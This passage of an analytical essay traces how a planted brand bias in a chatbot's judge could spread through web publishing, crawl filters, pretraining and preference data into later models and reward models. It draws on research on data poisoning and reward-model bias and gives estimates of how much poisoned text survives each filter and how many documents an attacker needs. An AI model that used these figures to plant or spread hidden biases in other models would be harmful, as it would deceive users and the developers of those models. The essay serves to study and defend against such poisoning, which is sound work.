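If the bias produced odd content, users would almost certainly notice and complain, as they did about the goblins. Baumgärtner and colleagues call some of their own attacks "over-aggressive" because the model mentioned the target in nearly every answer, relevant or not. In one output from *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, a claim that OpenAI is the best technology company appears in the middle of an explanation of faint galaxies.

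A more frequent bias is also easier for an auditor to find. An auditor would need to read about 22 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a bias that appears in 13% of all answers. The kettle bias appears in 13 answers in a million, so finding it this way would take about 230,000. An auditor could instead ask about kettles directly, but would have to suspect the bias first. About 90 answers from each of two models would then usually be enough to tell a 13% rate from a 2% one.

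But a bias can affect many kinds of answers without being conspicuous. Agreeing with users is a very general habit, and Shapira and colleagues cite evidence that it persists even in frontier models. People don't complain much when a model agrees with them. Brand mentions don't have to seem out of place either. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* describes poisoned models that worked the target phrase into their answers naturally.

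An attacker might therefore do best with an intermediate range of topics. Suppose the judge rewarded Brenmoor in any answer about kitchens, tea or wedding presents, and those made up 2% of questions. If the same 13% of those answers showed the bias, biased answers would be 200 times as common as with kettle questions alone, and each one would still read like ordinary advice. But fewer answers about tea mention a kettle maker to begin with, so the judge would have to give a larger bonus to reach 13%.

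## From published text into the next base model

People who publish a chatbot's recommendation for Brenmoor may shorten it, correct it or replace Brenmoor with the brand they sell. Any remaining praise reaches the training data only if a crawler copies the page, software extracts the text from the page's code, and filters keep that text. The developer then decides how heavily to weight that kind of text in training.

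Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web, is the usual source for open training sets. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that the archive leaves out text behind logins, inside apps and on sites that block crawlers, which excludes many of the major social media platforms. Common Crawl would therefore miss praise of Brenmoor in a private group but could pick it up from a small shop's blog.

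### From a web page to a training set

The most detailed figures for the later stages come from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which simulates an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages, hoping that some of the comments end up in training data. The researchers replaced real comments on archived pages with question-and-answer texts of about 38 words, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps of Dolma 3, a large open training set.

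| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a recognizable comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocked sites) | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The 0.13% applies to an attacker who tries pages at random. People who publish a chatbot's answer on their own site don't need a comment section, so only the other four stages matter to them. About 4% of the planted comments passed all four. Pages with comments may not be typical of buying guides, but judging by this figure, most published answers never reach a training set.

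The planted text was seldom the reason a page failed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Advertisements placed by automated ad networks fared much worse, because the text a crawler extracts does not include them. A paid banner for Brenmoor would therefore have no effect on the next model, while a blog post with the same message could.

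Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in the simulation. It probably wouldn't filter out a chatbot's advice either, since the chatbot words its answer differently for each person who asks the same question. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' test, rewriting removed nonsense strings but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Praise for a kettle is much more like those claims than like nonsense.

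### How much of the crawl is AI text?

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

AI text is more common on obscure sites. The researchers sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high for sites with links from other well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which consists of a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier, which covers 90% of all domains, including a dog-walking service and a pizza restaurant. The two lowest tiers accounted for almost four fifths of the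 growth in AI text since December 2021.

The estimated share of AI text also varies by language and type of site. It is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English, and 29.5% for .com addresses compared with about 6% for .gov and .edu. The study did not sort pages by topic, but English kettle advice on small commercial sites has all the features associated with a high share.

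*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole sites instead of pages, judging each site by 15 of its pages. Of the sites archived between January and July 2026, 20.9% had mostly machine-written text, up from 2.0% in late 2022. These sites sold goods and services more often than other sites. For about two thirds of the how-to queries that the researchers sent to Bing in 2025, at least one of the top 20 results led to a mostly machine-written site. The true share of such sites is probably higher, because the free detector the researchers used often misses text from the newest models.

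### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

All these estimates depend on software that guesses whether a text came from AI. If the true share of AI pages is $p$, the detector catches a fraction $a$ of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction $e$ of human pages, then the share it flags is

$$f = p\,a + (1-p)\,e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{f - e}{a - e}.$$

Visokay and colleagues measured the false-positive rate $e$ on pages crawled before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text and practically every flag was a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. It caught about 72% of English test texts known to come from AI. Given the two English rates, if the detector flags 27% of pages, the true share of AI pages is about 33%. The full model estimates error rates separately by language and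 kind of page, adds a second detector for pages with English text, and reweights the sample to match the whole crawl.

The correction depends on the accuracy of those error rates. For text in other languages, Open Pangram caught 36% of the AI-written test texts, which came from 2023 models. The second detector was hardly better than chance on web pages, so the result depends mostly on Open Pangram. The researchers also treat every early flag as an error and assume that the two detectors miss different texts, and both choices lower the estimate. Their 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% looks narrower than the real uncertainty.

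The Pew Research Center's figures support that suspicion. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and the same Open Pangram model, and found signs of AI in 10% of English pages from July 2026. They did not correct for detector errors, but even if their setup also missed 28% of AI pages, a correction would raise the figure only to about 13%, still far below 32.8%.

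The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of pages and the cut-off for a flag. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other standard page elements, and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Pew ran the detector on the whole text of each page, where menus could dilute the signs of AI. According to Pew's methodology, it set its cut-off to match a commercial version of the detector, and that cut-off flagged only about 1% of pages in crawls from before ChatGPT. For English pages, a range of 10% to 33% seems a fairer estimate than either figure alone.

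New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive month by month and checked the longest paragraph of each page's earliest saved copy. By mid-2025, its detector classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, again without a correction for errors. Pew got the same 35% for pages in its latest crawl that were dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10–15% of pages carry a date. A crawl also copies pages that have been online for years, so its overall share of AI text lags behind the share among new pages.

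### From AI text to one model's text

None of these percentages measures the share of training text that a biased model would write. A page counts as AI text even if a chatbot only polished it. A one-paragraph page also counts as much as a long guide, whereas training data is measured in words or word fragments. Filtering then changes the mix, and developers may repeat some sources, skip others, and combine new crawls with old ones. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), DCLM-Pool, a large collection of web pages from before 2023, probably contains only a small amount of AI text.

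AI text also comes from many different models. Suppose AI wrote 33% of the kettle advice in a new training set, and the biased model wrote 30% of that. The biased model would then have written about 10% of all the kettle advice, which is its recirculated share. If 13% of the biased model's kettle answers praise Brenmoor and 2% of all other kettle advice does, about 3.1% of the combined advice would praise Brenmoor. If AI wrote only 10% of the kettle advice, which is closer to Pew's figure, the result would be 2.3%.

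A base model that matched this mixture would therefore start with a rate of praise slightly above the 2% its predecessor started with. The rise would be easy to miss, and its size depends on how much of the biased model's text remains after filtering.

### Do quality filters favour AI text?

Developers usually keep only a small part of a crawl. Many use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page for its resemblance to good text, and keep the highest-scoring pages. This dilutes the bias if chatbot prose scores lower than human prose, but raises the AI share if it scores higher. For example, a filter that kept 10% of AI-written kettle pages but only 5% of human-written ones would raise the AI share from 33% to about 50%, even if it could not recognize a brand or detect AI text.

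There is reason to expect such a preference, because the examples of good text often come from AI. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the classifier behind DCLM, another large open training set. That classifier's good examples are popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and text from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers. *GneissWeb* (2025) relied on AI for all 200,000 good examples for its own classifier. Of these, 190,000 were machine-written textbooks, blog posts, stories and similar text, and a language model picked the other 10,000 from the web.

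A classifier also tends to rank pages higher if they resemble its good examples. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed exam-style questions from AI benchmarks into a large web collection and ranked everything with several classifiers. A classifier's training strongly influenced how high it ranked the questions. The test did not cover ordinary chatbot text, but a chatbot's answer to "Which kettle should I buy?" looks a lot like the instruction-and-answer examples used to train the DCLM classifier.

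Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, came closer to a direct test. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three classifiers they tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores. For the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a popular set of educational web pages, the average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the averages for the other two rose slightly more. Between 5% and 7% of the rewritten pages passed the usual cut-off of 3 although their originals had scored 2 or lower.

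These classifiers learn from scores that a large language model gave to sample pages. People graded 100 pages by the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. These pages were among those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

The experiment can't separate the effect of machine authorship from that of encyclopedic style, because the rewritten pages had both. Pages rewritten in the same style by a human editor might have gained just as much. The distinction matters less for a filter's effect on the loop, because chatbots often write orderly, explanatory prose anyway, but the size of the advantage for ordinary chatbot answers is unknown.

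Training-data filters reject some AI text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran Poison Fountain, a collection of defective generated text, through the filters of three training sets. C4's filters kept 50.8% of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and DCLM's kept 0.1%. The filters rejected it because it looks like technical documentation, not because of its defects. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored the same text above real web pages, and a filter that favours predictable wording would too. DCLM's result shows that training a filter on machine-written examples doesn't make it favour all machine-written text, so a filter could easily drop one kind and keep another.

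A planted bias could also get into the filter. If developers used the biased model to score sample pages, it might give higher scores to pages that praise Brenmoor, and the classifier could learn to do the same. The works on quality classifiers described here did not test this. The effect would probably be small for a single kettle brand, because few of the sampled pages would mention it.

Developers could try to remove AI text before training. *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes scoring a whole collection for machine-written text, and warns that legal, clinical and source-code text can look machine-written because it is naturally repetitive. With Open Pangram's error rates for English, deleting every flagged page would reduce an AI share of 33% to about 12%, but would also remove 4.5% of the human-written pages. This would remove only some of the biased model's text, unless the detector were especially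 good at recognizing that model.

Filters may eventually matter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* argues that with enough computing power, a model trained on an unfiltered crawl outperforms one trained on a filtered crawl. It projects that this would take an enormous amount of computation, up to about $10^{30}$ operations. If developers did stop filtering, AI text would enter training in the same proportion as on the web, without a classifier to raise or lower it.

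### How many documents does it take?

Once the praise is in the training set, the next model still has to learn it. In the best-known result about dose, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger during pretraining, whatever the size of the model or its training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that an attacker would have to post comments on between 100,000 and a million pages to get that many into a training set, which is feasible with automated posting.

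A preference for a kettle brand is harder to plant than a response to a secret trigger phrase, because many other documents also discuss kettles. Suppose a model imitates its training text exactly. If $N$ documents cover some situation and $n$ of them show the behaviour the attacker wants, the model will show that behaviour in a fraction $n/N$ of cases. A secret trigger phrase appears almost only in the poisoned documents, so $N$ is about equal to $n$ and the fraction is close to 1, no matter how much other text there is. With 250 planted pages among 100,000 pages of kettle advice, the fraction is 0.25%. If the training set and the number of ordinary kettle pages both double while the number of planted pages stays the same, the fraction roughly halves.

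Real models don't behave exactly this way, but the contrast explains why a fixed number of documents can be enough to create a trigger but not a preference. Questions about Brenmoor itself are an exception. The company has few web pages, so 250 new ones could dominate what a model learns about its name, much as poisoned documents dominate what it learns about a trigger. The model might then answer "Is Brenmoor any good?" enthusiastically but still recommend another brand to someone who asks for a kettle without mentioning Brenmoor.

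The comment study's preference tests, described earlier, used rivals such as Boeing and Airbus and models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When the same percentage of the training text was poisoned, up to 0.1%, the base models' preference shifted by roughly the same amount at every size, especially at the higher percentages. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, so 0.1% meant about 2.6 million poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 52 million for the largest. This fits the idea that a preference depends on the share of the text that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned documents, although the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two.

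The planted text was also very repetitive, since each experiment drew on only 40 short question-and-answer pairs. At the highest dose, we roughly estimate that even the smallest model would have trained on each pair more than a thousand times. Praise that a chatbot writes for thousands of users would vary much more in wording and setting, and the study doesn't show whether that makes it easier or harder to learn. The researchers tested the models on pairs that were not in the training data, so the models had learned more than the exact sentences.

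Experiments on broad attitudes have used far more than 250 documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) concludes that models trained on text about AI systems behaving well or badly come to behave the same way. Its researchers generated almost 15 million documents, including made-up news articles, research papers and film summaries. For each of 2,671 test questions, they generated an average of about 2,800 documents showing good behaviour and as many showing bad behaviour. A smaller dose might also work.

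A preference learned in pretraining must also survive the training that follows. An early study by Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that poison from pretraining could survive alignment training. They put the poison directly into the training data, mostly in a chat format that is easy to spot. The comment study also used less conspicuous formats, and fine-tuning removed most of the effect in its larger models. Those models are tiny compared with current ones, but if the trend continued at larger sizes, a base model's slight preference for Brenmoor could be almost gone in the finished chatbot, unless something in its later training restored it.

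### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In the cases described so far, the next model could learn to favour Brenmoor only from text that mentions Brenmoor. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can also pick up a preference from text that never mentions the thing preferred. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write number sequences. They then filtered the sequences and used them to train a second model, which started from the weights the first model had before it acquired the preference. The second model came to prefer owls too.

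A short calculation shows why this is possible. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and suppose that learning to prefer owls moved the first model by a small amount $\Delta$, to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. The second model, still at $\theta_0$, now learns to match the first model's outputs on some set of inputs. The difference between their outputs is approximately $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. One training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the second model by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. To see whether this goes in the same direction as the first model's move, multiply the two:

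$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so the second model's weights move towards the first model's or, at worst, neither towards nor away from them, whatever the inputs are about. Moving towards the first model's weights tends to change the second model's behaviour in other ways too, including giving it the preference for owls.

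The argument requires the two models to share a starting point. If they begin with unrelated weights, most of the difference between their outputs has nothing to do with owls, and matching those outputs won't necessarily move the second model in the direction of $\Delta$. This is consistent with the experiments, in which the preference generally failed to pass between models built on different base models.

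Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely explanation for a bias that returns through the web. A new base model normally starts from fresh random weights, and the biased model's text reaches it mixed with text from people and other chatbots, some of it edited. Subliminal learning is more plausible when a company fine-tunes a model on answers from an earlier version with the same starting weights. In that case, removing every mention of Brenmoor from the answers might not remove the preference.

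### Traces of older models

Wording that chatbots favour has already become more common in crawls. Bestvater and colleagues counted several such features in pages published after ChatGPT's release, and compared early 2023 with 2026:

| Feature | Uses per 10,000 words, early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item of a list | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| Words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry" | 11.9 | 26.0 |
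| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The increase in AI-typical words looks less steady in the half-yearly figures. Most of it came between the first and second halves of 2023, and use has fallen slightly since late 2025. Few pages in the earliest crawls could have been dated after ChatGPT's release, so the starting values may be unreliable. People may also have picked up some of these words themselves, and the list includes ordinary words such as "key" and "essential".

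Even so, this is the closest thing in the crawl data to a measured trace of a chatbot's preferences. These preferences arose without anyone planting them, and enough text containing them reached the web to show up in random samples of pages. They are stylistic, though, so they appear far more often than a preference for one kettle brand would.

Dolezal and colleagues also found that the AI-written pages in their samples scored about twice as high for positive sentiment, on average, as other pages, and were more similar to one another in meaning. This might help a brand, because a cheerful recommendation for its kettle would hardly stand out among such pages to a reader or a filter.

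It is less clear what later models learned from these pages. Visokay and colleagues expect future models to write less like people and more like their predecessors, but they measured web pages, not models. A new model that overuses "delve" could have learned the habit from crawled AI text, from direct training on an older model's answers, or from a judge that rewarded the same style again. If a model introduced itself by another chatbot's name, that would point more specifically to that chatbot, but the model could have learned the name from web pages or from the chatbot's answers in its fine-tuning data.

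## How the next judge and preference dataset take up the bias

A new judge learns in two stages and can pick up an old bias in either one. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it starts with whatever that model learned from the web. They then train it on preference data, and the answers in that data often come from models already in public use.

### The language model underneath

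Developers make a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They keep the other weights and adjust them by training on preference pairs. If those weights already connect Brenmoor with good advice, the connection could affect the judge's scores before preference training begins.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such leftovers in ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma and six on Meta's Llama. They had each model score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad values. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual achievement, while communion words, such as "love" and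 "friends", concern relationships.

The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect a value and not just a preference for certain words. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, so a random score from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The contrast was sharper among the ten highest-scoring words in the vocabulary. For Gemma, an average of five concerned communion and none concerned agency, while the averages for Llama were 3.67 and 2.33.

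The same split appeared in the word probabilities of the Gemma and Llama language models themselves, including versions that had only been pretrained. At least part of the preference therefore seems to arise before any training on preference data. In 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, the gap generally widened as the models got larger.

Public reward models also differ in the preference data their developers used, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a small Gemma model and a small Llama model, using the same data and settings for both. On a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training, narrowed during the first third, and then levelled off without closing. In runs on a different dataset with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs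 or more.

Even that amount was not always enough. When the researchers added a reward model built on Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, the gap between it and the other two had not closed after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team had used a training method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's values too.

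### From model families to a few web pages

These experiments compare whole model families. Gemma and Llama differ in training text, design, size and chat training, and any of these could have contributed to the gap. The biased model's text might raise the rate of praise for Brenmoor in a base model's training data only from 2% to 3.1%. Christian and colleagues never varied a small share of one model's pretraining data, so their results don't show whether a judge would inherit such a slight difference.

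To check a method for comparing language models, the researchers planted a preference in a Gemma model by fine-tuning it to answer their questions with words such as "obedience" and "duty". The method detected the change. They report no test of a reward model built from that Gemma, which would have shown directly whether a judge inherits a planted preference.

The method does offer a way to express the size of a bias in a base model. It runs the formula for ideal preference training backwards. Any two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ can be treated as the same model before and after training on the reward

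$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. A rise in praise from 2% to 3.1% multiplies the odds by about 1.57, which corresponds to a bonus $b$ of $0.45\beta$. If the new judge carried a bonus of that size, training on its scores would multiply the odds by 1.57 again and take the next model from 3.1% to 4.8%. The returned text would then count twice, once through the model's own starting point and once through its judge. Christian and colleagues make the general point that correcting for a bias in the starting model solves only half the problem, because the reward can contain the same bias.

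Whether a judge would inherit the full bonus is unknown. A slight lean could easily disappear while the reward model learns to score answers. But if a judge does inherit a lean towards Brenmoor, adding general preference data might do little to remove it, because such data contains very little that would correct a bias about kettles. Parikh found that brand recommendations rarely come up in the OLMo 3 data, whereas broad values such as independence and friendship presumably come up often in 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers.

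### Who writes the answers in preference data

UltraFeedback is one of the most widely reused preference datasets. Its prompts come from several public collections, including TruthfulQA and Evol-Instruct, and its answers from a range of language models, such as WizardLM and Falcon (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Preference Leakage*). The model that favours Brenmoor could contribute answers to a dataset like this.

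Public chat logs are another source. One of them, WildChat, contains about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a part of the Tulu 3 preference data in which the prompts come from WildChat and the answers come from 24 language models. Each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer. Parikh counts 22 models for Tulu 3, so the two sources may be counting different things.

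Reusing only the prompts keeps ChatGPT's logged replies out of the pool, but the prompts may still carry traces of those replies. Someone who has just read a recommendation for Brenmoor might ask whether the Brenmoor comes in red, and every model that answers this prompt would then have a reason to mention the brand. A bias could return more directly if the logged replies were reused too.

Developers also merge preference datasets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes one such collection, made by Skywork and used to train many of the best open reward models. Three of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues compared are Skywork's own. The reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 pairs also learned from Skywork's data. Judges with different names are therefore not necessarily independent, and biased answers in one source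 dataset could reach several of them through a shared collection.

### Small skews in the data

A reward model can turn a slight imbalance in its data into a consistent preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time. They then tested seven models, including four reward models trained on this collection, on pairs rewritten to differ mainly in one feature. When that feature was list formatting, they report an 89.5% preference for the list version.

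The formula for preference probabilities shows how this can happen. A win rate of 65.5% corresponds to a bonus of $\ln(0.655/0.345)$, or about 0.64 points. A reward model that has learned this bonus adds it every time, so a list always scores higher than an otherwise equal answer. If answers praising Brenmoor won 55% of their comparisons, the bonus would be only 0.2 points, but they would still always score higher than otherwise equal answers.

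Jargon is a clearer example of an error than lists, which the people in the study often preferred too. In the training data, answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon test pairs. Across five features, the correlation between a feature and a reward model's choices averaged 0.36, compared with −0.12 for human choices. The human test had only 100 pairs per feature, and it doesn't establish that the skewed data caused the reward models' preference. They could also have inherited it from their base models.

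### Preference for a familiar style

A judge can also favour the biased model's answers for their general style, and the praise for Brenmoor would benefit along with everything else in them. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, they calculated how probable the text was according to a language model $m$, adjusted for length, and subtracted the median for the other models:

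$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x).$$

A high value means that the answer reads more like something $m$ would write than what the others would write. The researchers computed this value for ten language models and 4,800 answers from the Tulu data, and compared the results with the scores from five reward models.

The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reached 0.37. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.1 means that the more $m$-like of two random answers gets the higher score about 53% of the time. At 0.37, the figure is about 63%.

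All five reward models, including those built on Llama, had their strongest positive correlation with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so they weren't simply favouring their own families. One Llama-based reward model penalized the style of the older Llama 2 models. The test didn't hold quality constant, so Qwen2.5-7B might also just be good at recognizing answers that deserve high scores. If the biased model happened to write in a style that judges favour, its answers would win more often whatever the reason for that preference, so the distinction matters less for the loop.

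Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against one another. The researchers use "preference leakage" to mean a judge's tendency to favour students of a related model.

The score measures how far a student model's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average win rate under both judges, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and the 10-point excess is 20% of that average. The reported score is the mean for the two students. With Mistral-7B as the student model, it was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and near zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage is common but not universal.

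The researchers then varied the relationship for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

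The second and third rows are the most relevant to the loop. A Mistral model learned from a large model's answers and then wrote the training data for a new Mistral model. The original judge favoured the new model almost as much as one trained directly on the large model's answers. But both Mistral models started from the same weights, and the second learned only from the first. A web crawl would mix in much more text from other sources. When the researchers diluted the training answers with other data, leakage fell roughly in proportion, and they found no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

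Style accounted for part of the effect. In a follow-up test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic cues cut the score for one pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage also tended to be larger for subjective questions than for those with a definite answer, such as math problems, and advice about which kettle to buy is mostly subjective.

Li and colleagues measured how existing judges evaluate students, and did not train a new judge on the results. Still, a judge that scores a response pool does much the same task as the judges they studied. If its developers built it from the biased model or from that model's answers, it might give higher scores to answers from the same source, including answers that praise Brenmoor.

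### A bias can win because the answers are better

A judge with no preference for Brenmoor or for the biased model's style can still reward the brand if praise for it tends to appear in better answers. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering, because the model being trained influences the data that trains it.

In one demonstration, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of answers. The good answers were accurate, safe and full of the word "AI", whether or not it was relevant. The bad ones lacked the word and were unhelpful or told the user to do something harmful. The model learned to mix the two, mainly when a prompt contained "can you".

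The researchers collected four answers from this model for each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time.

The resulting dataset was still heavily skewed toward answers containing the keyword. Only the winner contained it in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the loser did in 0.12%. The skew was similar when 20 people judged answers to 1,000 prompts, at 36.05% and 1.31%.

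A reward model trained on the dataset then learned to favour the keyword itself. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, by an average margin of 0.61 points. That margin is small compared with the skew in the data, where odds of 41.21 to 0.12 would imply a bonus of about 5.8 points if the keyword were the only reason for winning. As a rough reading, the keyword accounts for around a tenth of the advantage in the reward model's scoring, and the quality of the answers accounts for the rest.

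A tenth was enough for both reinforcement learning and DPO to raise the share of answers with the keyword to 100%. The reinforcement learning used a very weak penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.001, so a bonus of 0.61 gives $b/\beta = 610$. For a ratio that large, the formula for ideal training predicts that use of the keyword is practically certain.

| Model and method | Keyword rate before | Keyword rate after |
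|---|---|---|
| Main model, reinforcement learning or DPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| Main model, best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Model trained without the "can you" condition, best of 16 | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Model with a weaker link between keyword and quality, best of 16 | 11.0% | 33.2% |

With models built in the same way, best-of-N sampling also increased sexist and populist claims, requests for more resources, and promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike.

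Hahm and colleagues tried replacing the judge with four public reward models that had never seen the skewed data. All four preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar. Best-of-N sampling still selected more answers with the keyword as N increased, because those answers were better. A judge without the planted bias may therefore strengthen that bias even if it ranks the biased version of any given answer lower.

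Removing the link between the keyword "AI" and answer quality prevented best-of-N sampling from making the keyword more common. The researchers did this by training a model whose answers were about equally good with and without "AI". Pairs in which only the losing answer contained the keyword were slightly more frequent than pairs in which only the winning answer did.

The weaker link in the table may still have been strong. The instructions were to write keyword answers only slightly better than the bad ones, but only the winner contained the keyword in 22.56% of pairs, while only the loser did in 0.66%, a ratio of about 34 to 1. Comparing the best of four answers with the worst also exaggerates small differences. The experiment shows that the original, extreme contrast isn't necessary, but not how small an advantage would be enough.

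The spread of the bias also has a natural limit. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly added answers from the latest trained model to the preference data and restarted training from the original model. By the fifth round, the keyword was spreading much more slowly, because most of the new pairs had it in both answers. When both answers praise Brenmoor, a judge has no reason to favour or reject the praise. But answer quality also improved more slowly.

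### Training another model on the skewed dataset

In most of these experiments, the judge went on to train or select from the same model that wrote the skewed data. To spread from one company to another, a bias would have to affect a model that didn't write that data. Hahm and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, which they first fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary conversations.

The researchers checked that good answers from these clean models did not contain "AI" more often. When they used an independent reward model to select the best of N answers, the keyword became slightly rarer as N rose from 4 to 16. They then built reward models from the clean models, trained them on the skewed dataset, and used them for reinforcement learning.

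At the point in training where answer quality was highest, the keyword rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama, multiplying the odds by about 2.5 and 1.4. These increases are far smaller than the jump to 100% in the main experiment, although the dataset was just as skewed. This suggests that the link between bias and quality in the model's own answers caused much of that jump.

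The Llama result is fairly uncertain. If the test used 500 prompts, as the main experiments did, the increase would be from 55 answers to 75, which chance could nearly explain. The test also compares each model with its version before reinforcement learning, rather than with a copy trained on clean preferences. The experiment is still the closest published evidence for the dataset route, because a biased model's answers passed through preference data and a new judge into different models.

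The researchers also diluted the skewed pairs with ordinary preference data. They tested mixtures in which 0%, 3% or 5% of pairs had the keyword only in the winner. Amplification emerged at 5% and was comparable to that from the undiluted dataset. A bias about a single product would rarely affect even 5% of pairs.

### Would praise for Brenmoor come with better answers?

Hahm and colleagues linked bias to quality on purpose, and they say it is still an open question whether alignment tampering arises in ordinary training. But they cite research in which reward models trained to favour truthful answers also showed a political bias, so unrelated traits can become linked unintentionally.

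The original biased judge wouldn't create such a link by itself. In ideal preference training, a constant bonus raises the probability of every answer that praises Brenmoor by the same factor, so good answers with praise gain no more than bad ones. Best-of-N sampling could create the opposite link. With a bonus of 1 point, an answer that praises Brenmoor can win even if it is almost a point worse than a rival without praise. If the next model learned from such winners, its answers with praise might be slightly worse on average than its others, and an unbiased judge would tend to reject them.

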